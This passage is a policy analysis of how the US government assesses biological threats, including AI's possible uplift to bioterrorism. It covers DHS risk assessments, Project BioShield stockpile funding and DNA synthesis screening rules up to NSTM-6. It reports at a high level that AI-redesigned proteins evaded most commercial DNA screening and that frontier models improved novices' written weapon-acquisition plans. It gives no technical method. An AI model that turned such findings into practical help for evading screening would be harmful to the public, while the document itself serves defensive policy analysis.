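Officials at two agencies could describe the trial correctly and still reach different conclusions. Those at a health agency might look at the main result, in which chatbots made no significant difference, and conclude that researchers have found no uplift, while those at a defence agency might look at the top of the estimated range and conclude that nobody has ruled out a dangerous amount of it.

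Health regulators and defence planners disagree because they are used to avoiding different kinds of mistake. Health regulators expect the maker of a drug to prove that it works, since approving a useless drug does harm. Defence planners have to prepare for threats before anyone has proved they are real, because the first proof may come from an attack.

The two agencies could make progress by agreeing on a more precise question. A rough calculation from Hong and colleagues' range gives about an 85% probability that chatbots help at all on a typical task, but only about 13% that they at least double the chance of success. Both agencies could accept these figures and still disagree about whether 13% is enough to justify new safeguards. That is a policy question, which an official with authority over both could settle. If each agency reports only "no effect" or "serious concern", the official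 cannot tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about what to do.

### The bioterrorism risk assessments

The US government has been combining evidence in this way for two decades. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide spending on biodefence. He told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to carry them out with other agencies, and it completed the first on January 31, 2006, according to the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies that advised the government on science.

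DHS used event trees to rank 28 biological agents by risk. An event tree is a branching diagram that begins with an attacker's choice of weapon and target and follows each path through success or failure to the consequences. Each branch has a probability, and analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to get the likelihood of that scenario. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. The data on infectious diseases came from more than 2,800 scientific articles, and experts from the health and defence departments checked them.

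DHS then asked the National Research Council to review its method. In 2008 the council's committee recommended that the government stop using the assessment as a basis for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee said DHS had made mathematical mistakes and built disease models that needed data nobody had. It also found that DHS had complicated the work needlessly by requiring experts to give a range of possible probabilities for each event, when the average alone would have produced the same answer.

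The committee's main objection was to the fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can see that a target has become harder to attack and choose another. The National Research Council therefore argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts should start with the attacker's goals and knowledge of the country's defences, and then work out what the attacker would do.

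### Replies to the 2008 criticism

DHS (2008) answered that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' goals and likely reactions when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists would know which choices would cause the most damage, which even the US government could not always predict after years of modelling. Analysts would need to know what damage terrorists expected to cause, which is harder to discover than what terrorists are doing. DHS said that the committee had misunderstood parts of the work, and that the one real mathematical error had not affected the results. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the main one had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking.

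Ezell and colleagues, who included the manager of the DHS programme, defended the use of expert probabilities in 2010. They argued that analysts can estimate the chance of an attack given current defences and revise it when those defences change. This is reasonable, since any method needs some starting estimate of what attackers want, but it depends on analysts noticing when attackers have learned something new.

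*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) showed what can go wrong when they don't. Brown had served on the committee. The paper's example can be told as a choice between two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect only one port and cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both and cut the deaths at either to 200,000.

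A conventional analysis predicts an attack on port B, so the defender should concentrate there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, with a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- Concentrating on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
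- Protecting both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's probabilities were accurate, but they led to the worse choice because the attacker knew more by the time of the attack.

This is a serious problem for assessments of AI, because a chatbot could help attackers do this kind of research. Analysts who raise the chance of success to account for AI, but leave the chance of each kind of attempt unchanged, would miss how AI affects which attacks people choose. Better information would not always increase the danger. In another version of the example, the attacker can research both ports and sometimes learns that neither attack would work. The chance of any attack then falls from 100% to 72%.

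The committee also objected that DHS published only relative risks, scaled so that the total for all agents was 1 or 100. DHS replied that White House officials had wanted relative figures. Relative risks are enough for dividing a fixed budget among known threats, but they cannot show whether AI has made those threats worse. If chatbots doubled the risk from every agent, the published results would not change. The committee's objection has therefore become stronger with time. The problem is easy to fix, since DHS described removing the scaling as a "push of a button" change.

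### The assessments ordered in 2023

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI commissioned two assessments of biological risk, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and report to the president. The Defense Department had 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity.

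The order required DHS to consult the Energy Department and the White House science office. It did not name the health department, although health officials are the government's main source of evidence on consequences. DHS spoke to the major AI developers, universities, think tanks and companies that evaluate models, according to FedScoop's *DHS official: AI could exacerbate chemical and biological threats*. It left most questions about nuclear and radiological weapons to the Energy Department, which was writing a separate classified report.

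MeriTalk reported that DHS finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, close to the deadline, and published it on June 21. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's central warning, that AI might improve attackers' "ability to conceptualize and conduct" attacks. According to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*, DHS found that AI lowers the barrier to experiments on new molecules, but that some biological and chemical models often failed or gave false answers. DHS expected the models' accuracy to improve.

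Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the DHS office that wrote the report, told FedScoop that people compared using ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder. She thought the help was still mostly limited to the computer screen and that the danger of it extending to physical work was perhaps three to five years away. Her account helps in estimating the chance that an attempt would succeed, but is of little help in estimating how many people would try. DHS also found that AI companies were testing their models in different ways, which makes it harder for a government to combine their results.

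The second assessment, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025), examined biological design tools. It concluded that these tools could already help design simple harmful molecules, such as toxins, but that the damage would probably remain local. The tools had only a limited ability to help modify existing pathogens. None could design a virus from scratch, and the report's committee knew of no data suitable for training one to do so. Making anything that a tool designed was still a major obstacle.

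The committee assessed what AI added to people's capabilities, not the whole risk. To estimate the whole risk, someone in government still had to combine the committee's findings with an earlier National Academies framework, as the committee recommended. That framework also covers the resources an attacker would need and how well a government could respond.

It also recommended that the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, develop an "if-then" strategy, deciding in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. For example, if scientists assembled a certain kind of dataset, the government would watch for AI models trained on it. This is more practical than predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive, because officials can see new datasets before anyone trains a model on them.

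Trump revoked the 2023 order before the National Academies published the study. Three days later, he issued another order, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, telling three senior advisers to review what agencies had done under the old one and to help write a new AI plan within 180 days. The revocation did not stop the study, which had Defense Department funding, and it could not undo the DHS report. But the president who had asked for both assessments, and would have expected agencies to act on them, was no longer in office.

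The government has since paid closer attention to AI and hacking, the focus of Executive Order 14409. For biology, the Congressional Research Service suggested in November 2026 that Congress could direct the next biodefense threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology, as one Senate bill proposed. Congress had not yet done so.

### How quickly a finding can age

The National Academies' conclusion about viruses went out of date sooner than most. In September 2025, six months after the Academies' study appeared, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, that they had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in August 2026.

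The committee may have been right. The scientists gave the AI a well-studied virus as a guide, so a strict reader could say it had not started from scratch. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* points out that viruses of this kind do not infect people. Their genomes are also small, and designing such a virus is a long way from designing one that could cause a pandemic.

But the result comes close to one of the committee's triggers. The committee had recommended that the government assess the risk of weapons development if AI models could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Sixteen of the AI's designs worked in the laboratory. Biologists would have to judge whether that counts as "predictably", and under an if-then strategy someone in government would have needed that judgement in September 2025, without waiting almost a year for the *Science* paper.

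Findings about what AI cannot do tend to go out of date first, because a single success can overturn them. Findings about physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of making a working virus, probably last longer, since equipment and skills spread more slowly than software. A joint assessment should date each finding separately and name someone to check the ones most likely to change. The bioterrorism assessments were done every two years, which would be too slow for design tools. The National Research Council's 2008 review recommended a quick way to assess new and poorly understood threats between full assessments.

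### Dissent, confidence and secrecy

Agencies that agree on the wording of a joint assessment may still disagree about the risk. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Ezell and colleagues recount that State Department staff took this to mean a fairly low chance and asked Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. He said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When Kent asked his co-authors, who had approved the same wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

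US intelligence agencies now use standard probability ranges for words such as "likely" and keep likelihood, the chance that something will happen, separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst might judge an attempt unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the agencies have few sources. The distinction is essential for AI and biology because a low likelihood would be reassuring if confidence were high, but is a reason to collect more evidence when confidence is low.

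Averaging the agencies' views would hide their disagreement. If half the experts put the chance of an event at 20% and half put it at 80%, an average of 50% matches nobody's opinion. In their 2021 assessment of the origins of COVID-19, the intelligence agencies set out their differences instead. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not choose. Some readers found this unsatisfying, but they could see that the evidence had not settled the question. A joint assessment of AI should do the same and also identify which assumption divides the agencies, so that officials know what evidence might resolve the disagreement.

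Independent reviews can also leave out dissent. DHS complained that Stephen Pollock, a member of the National Research Council's committee, had defended part of DHS's method at a meeting in February 2007, but that the final report did not include his view. This is only DHS's account, and Pollock may have changed his mind.

Secrecy makes it harder to combine the evidence, because some terms of the formula are more secret than others. Governments can publish much of what they know about disease and some results of model tests, but they usually have to keep intelligence on who might attempt an attack classified. A public version of the assessment may therefore describe what AI can do and how many people an attack could kill, but leave out how likely anyone is to try. Readers may assume that this likelihood is high, or they may ignore it. The government could reduce the problem by describing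 the likelihood broadly, such as by stating whether the agencies think attempts have become more likely since the last assessment, without revealing sources.

Reviewing a document for secrets can also give an agency an early chance to defend itself. DHS received the National Research Council's draft in January 2008 for a security review, but its staff also wrote a long rebuttal of the findings and sent it to the National Academies months before the report came out. Factual corrections are useful at that stage, and DHS had some plausible ones. But a joint assessment will sometimes criticise an agency whose secrets it contains, so it would be safer to have different people check the draft for secrets and respond to the criticism.

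## From a threat finding to a requirement for medical countermeasures

Neither of the assessments ordered in 2023 obliged an agency to buy anything. One kind of US government finding about biological threats, called a material threat determination, does carry legal consequences. In it, the Secretary of Homeland Security formally finds that an agent threatens the population enough to affect national security. After that finding, the health department, HHS, must decide whether the country needs medical countermeasures against the agent, such as vaccines, drugs and diagnostics. HHS can then use a special fund to buy them.

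Congress created this procedure in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. A company that develops an anthrax vaccine has few likely customers apart from governments, so it has little reason to invest unless it expects one of them to buy. The Act therefore allows the US government to guarantee a market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

### From determination to delivery

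Under the U.S. Code, as amended through 2022, the secretary of homeland security first assesses current and emerging chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, consults HHS and other departments, and determines which agents are material threats. The secretary must use all relevant intelligence the department is entitled to see, however highly classified. The law requires this work "on an ongoing basis" but sets no deadline for any particular agent, so a secretary can prevent a purchase by not issuing a determination. The department cannot use the special fund for the analysis and must pay for it from its own budget.

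The HHS secretary then assesses how exposure to the agent would affect public health and decides whether countermeasures are necessary. If HHS decides they are not, the process ends. Neither department can easily hide a determination, because they must notify Congress promptly of each new one and send Congress the full list by March 15 every year.

The law also makes the HHS secretary responsible for deciding how much to buy. The secretary must consider how much the stockpile needs, whether manufacturers could deliver that amount within ten years, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. In practice, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an HHS agency, sets requirements for product types, quantities and capabilities. It first consults the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), in which health agencies meet officials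 from Defense, Veterans Affairs, Agriculture and other departments. HHS set up PHEMCE in 2006 and Congress wrote it into law in 2019, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). Its members can influence a requirement but cannot overrule the secretary, and setting a requirement does not provide the money to meet it.

If no suitable product exists, the two secretaries may jointly ask the president to approve a public call for one, with a commitment to buy it. Their proposal should estimate the number of doses and the price per dose, and set minimum standards of safety and effectiveness. Either secretary can block the proposal by refusing to join it, and the president can reject it. An approved commitment still depends on Congress providing the money.

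The contracts are handled by the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of ASPR that helps companies through late-stage development. BARDA draws on the special reserve fund, for which Congress authorised $7.1 billion between 2019 and 2028. Up to half of that can go to development instead of purchases. BARDA can buy a product before regulators approve it if the data suggest that it will qualify for approval within ten years. Companies normally receive nothing until they deliver, although HHS can advance 10% of a contract's value and then pay 5% for each milestone, up to half the contract.

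The products go to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. The special fund pays for the first purchases, but the stockpile often has to replace expired doses from its own annual budget. If that budget is too small, the country can lose a product without anyone deciding to give it up, and a manufacturer with no other customers may stop making it.

### Anthrax, from 2004 to 2029

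The largest early BioShield contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, was worth $878 million, more than a third of everything HHS had awarded under the programme. HHS cancelled it in December 2006, less than two and a half years after the Act became law, because the company had missed a milestone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2007). The rule against paying before delivery protected the government's money but required a company to finance years of difficult work before it could earn much from the sale.

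HHS later used Project BioShield to buy a different anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus. According to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), the stockpile takes over paying for it in 2026, at $30 million a year until 2029. The stockpile took over paying for Anthim, an anthrax treatment, in 2025 and would need $112.5 million a year for it from 2027. The plan estimates a total need of $1.4 billion for anthrax over five years.

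Smallpox has an even stronger claim on the budget, because Congress separately requires HHS to keep enough smallpox vaccine in the stockpile, although the secretary decides how much is enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS committed nearly $5 billion to countermeasures between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 funding. Three-quarters of it went to anthrax and smallpox, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

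This is the best evidence that an assessment with legal force can lead to action. The government has vaccines and drugs that companies would probably not have made for any other buyer. But the doses expire, and replacing them each time leaves less money for other threats. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that ten years after the Act, the government still had no countermeasures against many of the agents it had judged most dangerous.

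### Old assessments and missed reviews

In 2007 HHS published a plan for developing and buying countermeasures up to 2013, based mainly on risk assessments by HHS and Homeland Security. The National Research Council criticized Homeland Security's assessment in 2008, but HHS had not updated its plan by October 2011, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011). By then HHS had spent about $1.9 billion on development and $2.4 billion on purchases.

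From 2015 to 2019, experts from several agencies reviewed the stockpile every year and recommended what it should hold. HHS suspended the process while it reorganised the expert group, and completed no annual reviews to guide its decisions for 2020, 2021 or 2022, as HSToday reported. Officials relied partly on older reviews during this gap, which covered the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Congress requires a five-year budget plan for countermeasures by March 15 each year, but after delivering one in March 2024, ASPR did not deliver the next until July 2026. The new plan covers 2025 to 2029, so the first of its five years was over when it appeared. Findings about AI can go out of date in much less time than the more than two years between these plans.

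### Requirements larger than budgets

GAO compared the stockpile with the experts' recommendations and found that it held most of the recommended types of product, but often not enough of them. HHS officials blamed their budget. The July 2026 plan shows how large the gap between requirements and funding still is. In the table, the second column shows what agencies think they need from 2025 to 2029, and the third shows what they would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026.

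| Agency or programme | Five-year need ($ billion) | At 2026 funding ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARDA | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| NIH | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

BARDA accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap. To close it, Congress would have to raise BARDA's funding from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, which seems very unlikely. The agencies made these estimates without considering other demands on the budget, so the plan is useful for showing Congress the size of the shortfall but much less useful for deciding which threats to leave uncovered.

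ASPR has dealt with part of the problem by changing the estimates. Earlier plans gave the cost of fully meeting the requirements for products moving to the stockpile. The 2026 plan lowers the estimates for an anthrax vaccine, a smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments, because the old ones did not match past funding or what manufacturers could produce. The new estimates are more realistic, but they blur the difference between what the country needs and what it can afford, so a reader who saw only them might think the danger had fallen.

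Congress and the administration have also used BioShield money for other purposes. By 2011 Congress was debating whether to keep diverting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. A company deciding whether to spend ten years on a drug would have noticed, because the government's promise to buy the drug is less reliable if the money can be spent elsewhere.

### After the reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

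PHEMCE has survived the recent reorganisations. In August 2026 ASPR described it as the government's central coordinating body for countermeasures, with regular meetings of senior leaders. ASPR was still part of HHS in October, but its leadership had changed. John Knox, who presented the budget plan in July, was principal deputy assistant secretary until at least late August. By October 22 Sean Kaufman held the post, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026). HHS was also looking for new members for the National Biodefense Science Board, an outside panel that advises on subjects such as genetic engineering.

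In August, Congress was still considering whether to renew the wider pandemic preparedness law that contains PHEMCE's legal foundation. The administration wants Congress to align the countermeasures budget plan more closely with the president's annual budget, which could make the plan harder to ignore.

The supply of new products may be less secure. NIH does much of the early research that BARDA later takes over. In February 2026, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop 'Biodefense' and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026). Employees took this as a sign of a larger change in priorities. NIH had also lost about a fifth of its workforce since January 2025. However, ASPR's plan shows NIH's spending on countermeasures rising from $2.9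 billion in 2025 to $3.5 billion in 2026. If the institute does turn away from biodefence, BARDA might not notice until it ran short of promising candidates several years later.

Homeland Security's position is less clear. White House budget records (OMB, 2026) show that its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the 2024 report on AI, still had its own account in July 2026. The administration's 2027 proposal would continue to fund the office's programmes, including BioWatch, which monitors the air for biological agents. But AFCEA, a defence and security technology association, reported that the proposal would also add more than $43 million to the research account of the department's cybersecurity agency for work the office used to do. Callahan, who was defending the office she led until 2025 but also knew its work well, argued in The Hill that dismantling it would make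 a successful attack more likely and save little money.

Closing the office would not end the power to issue determinations, because the law gives that power to the secretary, but it could scatter the analysts who provide the evidence. Other parts of the department are expanding their biological work. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Science and Technology Directorate has made biosurveillance, the detection of biological threats, one of its three main priorities and promises "large investments" in it. Better sensors would help the government notice an attack sooner, but HHS could not use them to decide which vaccines to buy beforehand.

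### A finding about AI and an agent already on the list

Suppose CAISI found that a new chatbot made it much easier for untrained people to misuse anthrax. Homeland Security has already determined that anthrax is a material threat, along with at least nine other biological agents, including those that cause smallpox, plague and Ebola. The determination has no levels, so the department could not move anthrax to a higher one. CAISI's most important finding, that more people could now carry out an attack, would have no automatic effect.

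HHS could respond by raising the quantity it requires, since more attackers might mean several attacks close together. But this would add to requirements that the stockpile already cannot meet. A finding about AI would probably affect the order of HHS's purchases more than the total. It might justify replacing expired anthrax drugs before buying something else. To make that choice, officials would need an estimate of how much the risk had risen compared with other threats.

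### Threats that are on no list

AI creates a different problem if it helps someone design an agent that nobody has seen before. The law covers emerging threats as well as current ones, but a determination has to be about an "agent", which this part of the law does not define. Homeland Security could perhaps argue that the word covers a whole family of viruses. HHS would then have to estimate how many doses the country needed against a disease whose severity and spread were unknown. BARDA might need years to develop a product, and an attacker could act before it was ready.

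The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI has fundamentally changed biological threats. The commission, based at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points to AI tools that can design new proteins, and to research in which most commercial DNA screening programs failed to detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. It also cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon when they had a frontier model, though written plans are weaker evidence than laboratory work. The screening research supports the commission's case better, because it shows directly that a defence built around known threats can miss new ones. The commission wants the government to invest in disease surveillance, diagnostics, faster discovery of countermeasures and better tracing of attacks to their source.

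The commission's proposals fit a capability-based requirement, which describes what the country must be able to do regardless of the agent. An agent-based requirement, by contrast, names the threat and the product, such as a number of doses of anthrax vaccine. A capability-based requirement might call for a drug that works against a whole family of viruses, a way to make a new vaccine within a set number of weeks, or a system that detects unusual outbreaks. Much of this would also be useful in natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if nobody attempted an attack.

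HHS has used both threat-based and capability-based priorities for years. In 2013 GAO counted 25 threat-based approaches and 14 capabilities among PHEMCE's priorities. In the 2026 plan, products that work against several threats, together with those for emerging infectious diseases, make up about 65% of the five-year need. That share overstates the shift towards capabilities because it includes pandemic influenza, the largest single threat in the plan, and because it reflects what agencies say they need, not what Congress has given them.

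BARDA's competition for new antiviral drugs is a clearer example. Contestants must look for drugs that work against several viruses in the same family. In August 2026 BARDA awarded $2.5 million to each of nine teams and increased the competition's total to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The winning teams are working on two families, which include the viruses that cause dengue, Zika and chikungunya. Any drug they produce could still fail against a new virus from a third family, so the competition has broadened the list of threats without eliminating it.

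### Sizing, funding and auditing a capability

Capabilities are harder to size than stocks of a known product. To decide how much anthrax vaccine to buy, HHS can estimate how many people an attack might expose and how many doses each would need. HHS has no equally obvious way to decide how many vaccine factories to keep on standby for an unknown disease. Officials could justify almost any number, and Congress would have little basis for choosing one.

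The BioShield fund is also a poor source of money for some capabilities. It pays to develop and buy drugs, biological products and medical devices against agents that Homeland Security has determined to be threats. A broad antiviral could qualify if it worked against at least one of those agents, but a disease surveillance network could not. HHS must also consider whether a product has a commercial market. A good dengue drug might sell widely, which would make it cheaper for the government to support but weaken the case for using a fund meant for products that nobody else will buy.

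Auditing is probably the most serious difficulty. GAO could compare the stockpile with the recommendations and show that it fell short, but auditors can't verify a promise to produce a new vaccine in 100 days by counting supplies. A government could let the necessary skills and equipment decline for years before an emergency exposed the failure, and cuts would be tempting because they would cause no visible shortage.

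These objections are good reasons to write capability requirements carefully, but not to reject them. Agent-based requirements also have problems with money and record-keeping, and in 2013 GAO found that HHS had not provided spending estimates for either kind. HHS could ask a manufacturer to produce a stated number of doses within a stated time, then run an unannounced drill each year with a harmless product. The law already allows HHS to pay companies to keep extra manufacturing capacity ready.

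The government would still need its stocks for known threats. People who have breathed in anthrax need antibiotics before they become ill, and even a very fast factory would be too slow. The sensible balance depends on how likely an attacker is to use a new agent instead of a familiar one, which is a question for the joint assessment. Existing stocks matter more if AI mainly helps beginners copy known methods, while the case for capabilities is stronger if it mainly helps experts design new agents.

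The BioShield procedure does not require anyone to tell HHS about CAISI's test results, or require HHS to act on them. ASPR names Defense, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture among PHEMCE's partners, but not Commerce, CAISI's parent department. HHS could use the results in its stockpile decisions without a new law. It already has to review the stockpile regularly and ensure that emerging threats and new technology are considered in deciding its contents. HHS could invite CAISI to join that review, and could state each year whether the latest tests had changed any quantity or priority.

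## From assessment to rules attached to federal funding

Stockpiled drugs limit the harm after an attack has begun. A government can also use its risk assessment to make attacks harder to carry out, and the US government has tried to do this by focusing on custom DNA. A chatbot's advice or a design tool's output is only information until someone makes the molecule it describes. Laboratories can order DNA from a manufacturer or make their own with a benchtop synthesizer. If neither the manufacturer nor the machine checks the sequence, the same AI is more useful to an attacker.

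Screening appeals to officials partly because they can support it without agreeing on how much chatbots help beginners. In the risk formula, screening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, because it adds an obstacle that good advice alone does not remove.

However, AI can also weaken screening. Most systems compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack warns that this comparison becomes less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence but preserves a dangerous function. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, wants Congress to make screening mandatory but thinks the technology must also improve.

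### From advice to a condition of funding

DNA companies were screening orders long before chatbots existed. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002. The government mostly gave advice, such as the voluntary best practices for sellers and buyers that HHS published on October 13, 2023 (HHS, 2023).

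Biden signed his AI order 17 days later and directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to go further. OSTP released the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29. OSTP presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

OSTP issued the framework before either of the two assessments that Biden commissioned in the same order had been published, and did not base it on them. It was probably able to act first because the concern was old and HHS had already described what good screening involved. A new finding about AI, with no response already prepared, would take longer to turn into a rule.

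OSTP used federal grants to reach private laboratories that a president could not simply command. An agency can require laboratories that accept its money to buy from certain suppliers. Under OSTP's screening framework, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

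Research institutions passed the condition on in their own rules. A contract clause at the Energy Department's Brookhaven National Laboratory required the contractor to buy from suppliers that "attest" to following the framework, and a statement on the supplier's public website was enough. Rutgers University told its researchers that the rules for suppliers would apply from April 26, 2025, and that researchers were responsible for following them. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house screening software and were supposed to apply NIST's standards where they existed. A laboratory could therefore meet the condition without learning how well its supplier's screening worked.

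### Eighteen months without a replacement

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on May 5, 2025, nine days after the condition took effect, going by the date at Rutgers. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, so the new version was due in early August. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Trump kept the connection to federal funding but asked for a way to enforce the rules and a set of steps to extend them to organisations without federal funding.

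No replacement framework had appeared by the end of August, and the White House biosecurity team had dwindled by then. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the administration as having "nixed" the old framework, but the order had not explicitly rescinded it and its timetable continued. Under that timetable, the minimum sequence length that suppliers should screen was due to fall from 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) to 50 on October 13, 2026.

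The same date brought a harder requirement for suppliers, who had to start catching sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had promised guidance on how to apply this standard but had not issued it by October 2. The president had already decided to replace the framework that contained the standard.

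During the delay, in June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for laws to require screening. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American companies that make DNA also signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Later that month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and what further legal authority it needed from Congress.

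### What NSTM-6 requires

On November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, the White House issued the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Agencies will phase it in over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027, four years after Biden's AI order.

Under the policy, organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and run their orders through a screening system that NIST has verified. The table compares the policy with its predecessor, based mainly on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account.

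| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with a screener that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers should report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
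| Records of orders | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

Direct reporting by screeners could help analysts estimate the chance of an attempt, as well as aid enforcement. A supplier sees only its own customers, but if many suppliers sent the FBI reports in a standard form, analysts could at least count suspicious orders and see whether the number was rising. Most flagged orders will probably turn out to be legitimate research, so the count would mean little until someone had investigated a good sample.

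A recipient that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. But the government might hesitate to cut off a large university over a single order, and the maximum penalty will deter universities less if they expect that hesitation.

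The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, offers a more flexible penalty. A recipient that falsely certifies that it follows the rules may have to pay up to three times what the government lost, plus fines. The false statement must matter to the government's decision to pay, and NSTM-6 treats compliance as part of that decision. Private whistleblowers can also bring cases under the Act and keep a share of the proceeds, so a laboratory manager who knows about improper purchases could start a case that federal auditors would have missed.

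### NIST's duties and NIST's money

Almost everything in the policy depends on NIST. It has to write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners, and maintain both the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. It also has to set reporting procedures and run tests designed to expose failures by screeners and suppliers. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes the policy as making these duties "subject to the availability of funding".

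NIST has done some of the groundwork. In its response to Executive Order 14292, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, reported that NIST's test dataset was effective and that industry generally supported NIST's definitions of a pass and a fail. The consortium wanted the government to look beyond lists of regulated organisms within 18 months and to judge sequences by the hazard they pose. It said NIST should be "funded and directed" to work on this with companies. The White House has now directed NIST to do so, but has also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget.

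Drew Endy of Stanford University raised the same problem, telling *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). If NIST is late, there will be no verified screeners, so suppliers cannot qualify and federally funded laboratories will have nowhere to buy. The government would not let research stop for long, so it would probably postpone the requirement or go back to accepting suppliers' own statements. Either would remove the policy's main improvement over the 2024 framework.

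Congress could prevent this by giving NIST separate funding for screening. The amount need not be large compared with the research funding that depends on it, but someone has to request it, and the office that wrote the policy does not control NIST's budget.

### Buyers outside the policy

NSTM-6 does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals that work without federal funding. Trump had asked for steps to reach them, but the White House only called for the policy to be carried out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". The Nuclear Threat Initiative found no means of enforcing this, and the White House could do no more through grant conditions.

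The policy may still affect private buyers indirectly. A company that has to screen orders from federally funded customers already has the software and staff, so it may find it simplest to screen everyone, though nothing requires it to. Whether a supplier seeks certification depends on how much federally funded business it would otherwise lose.

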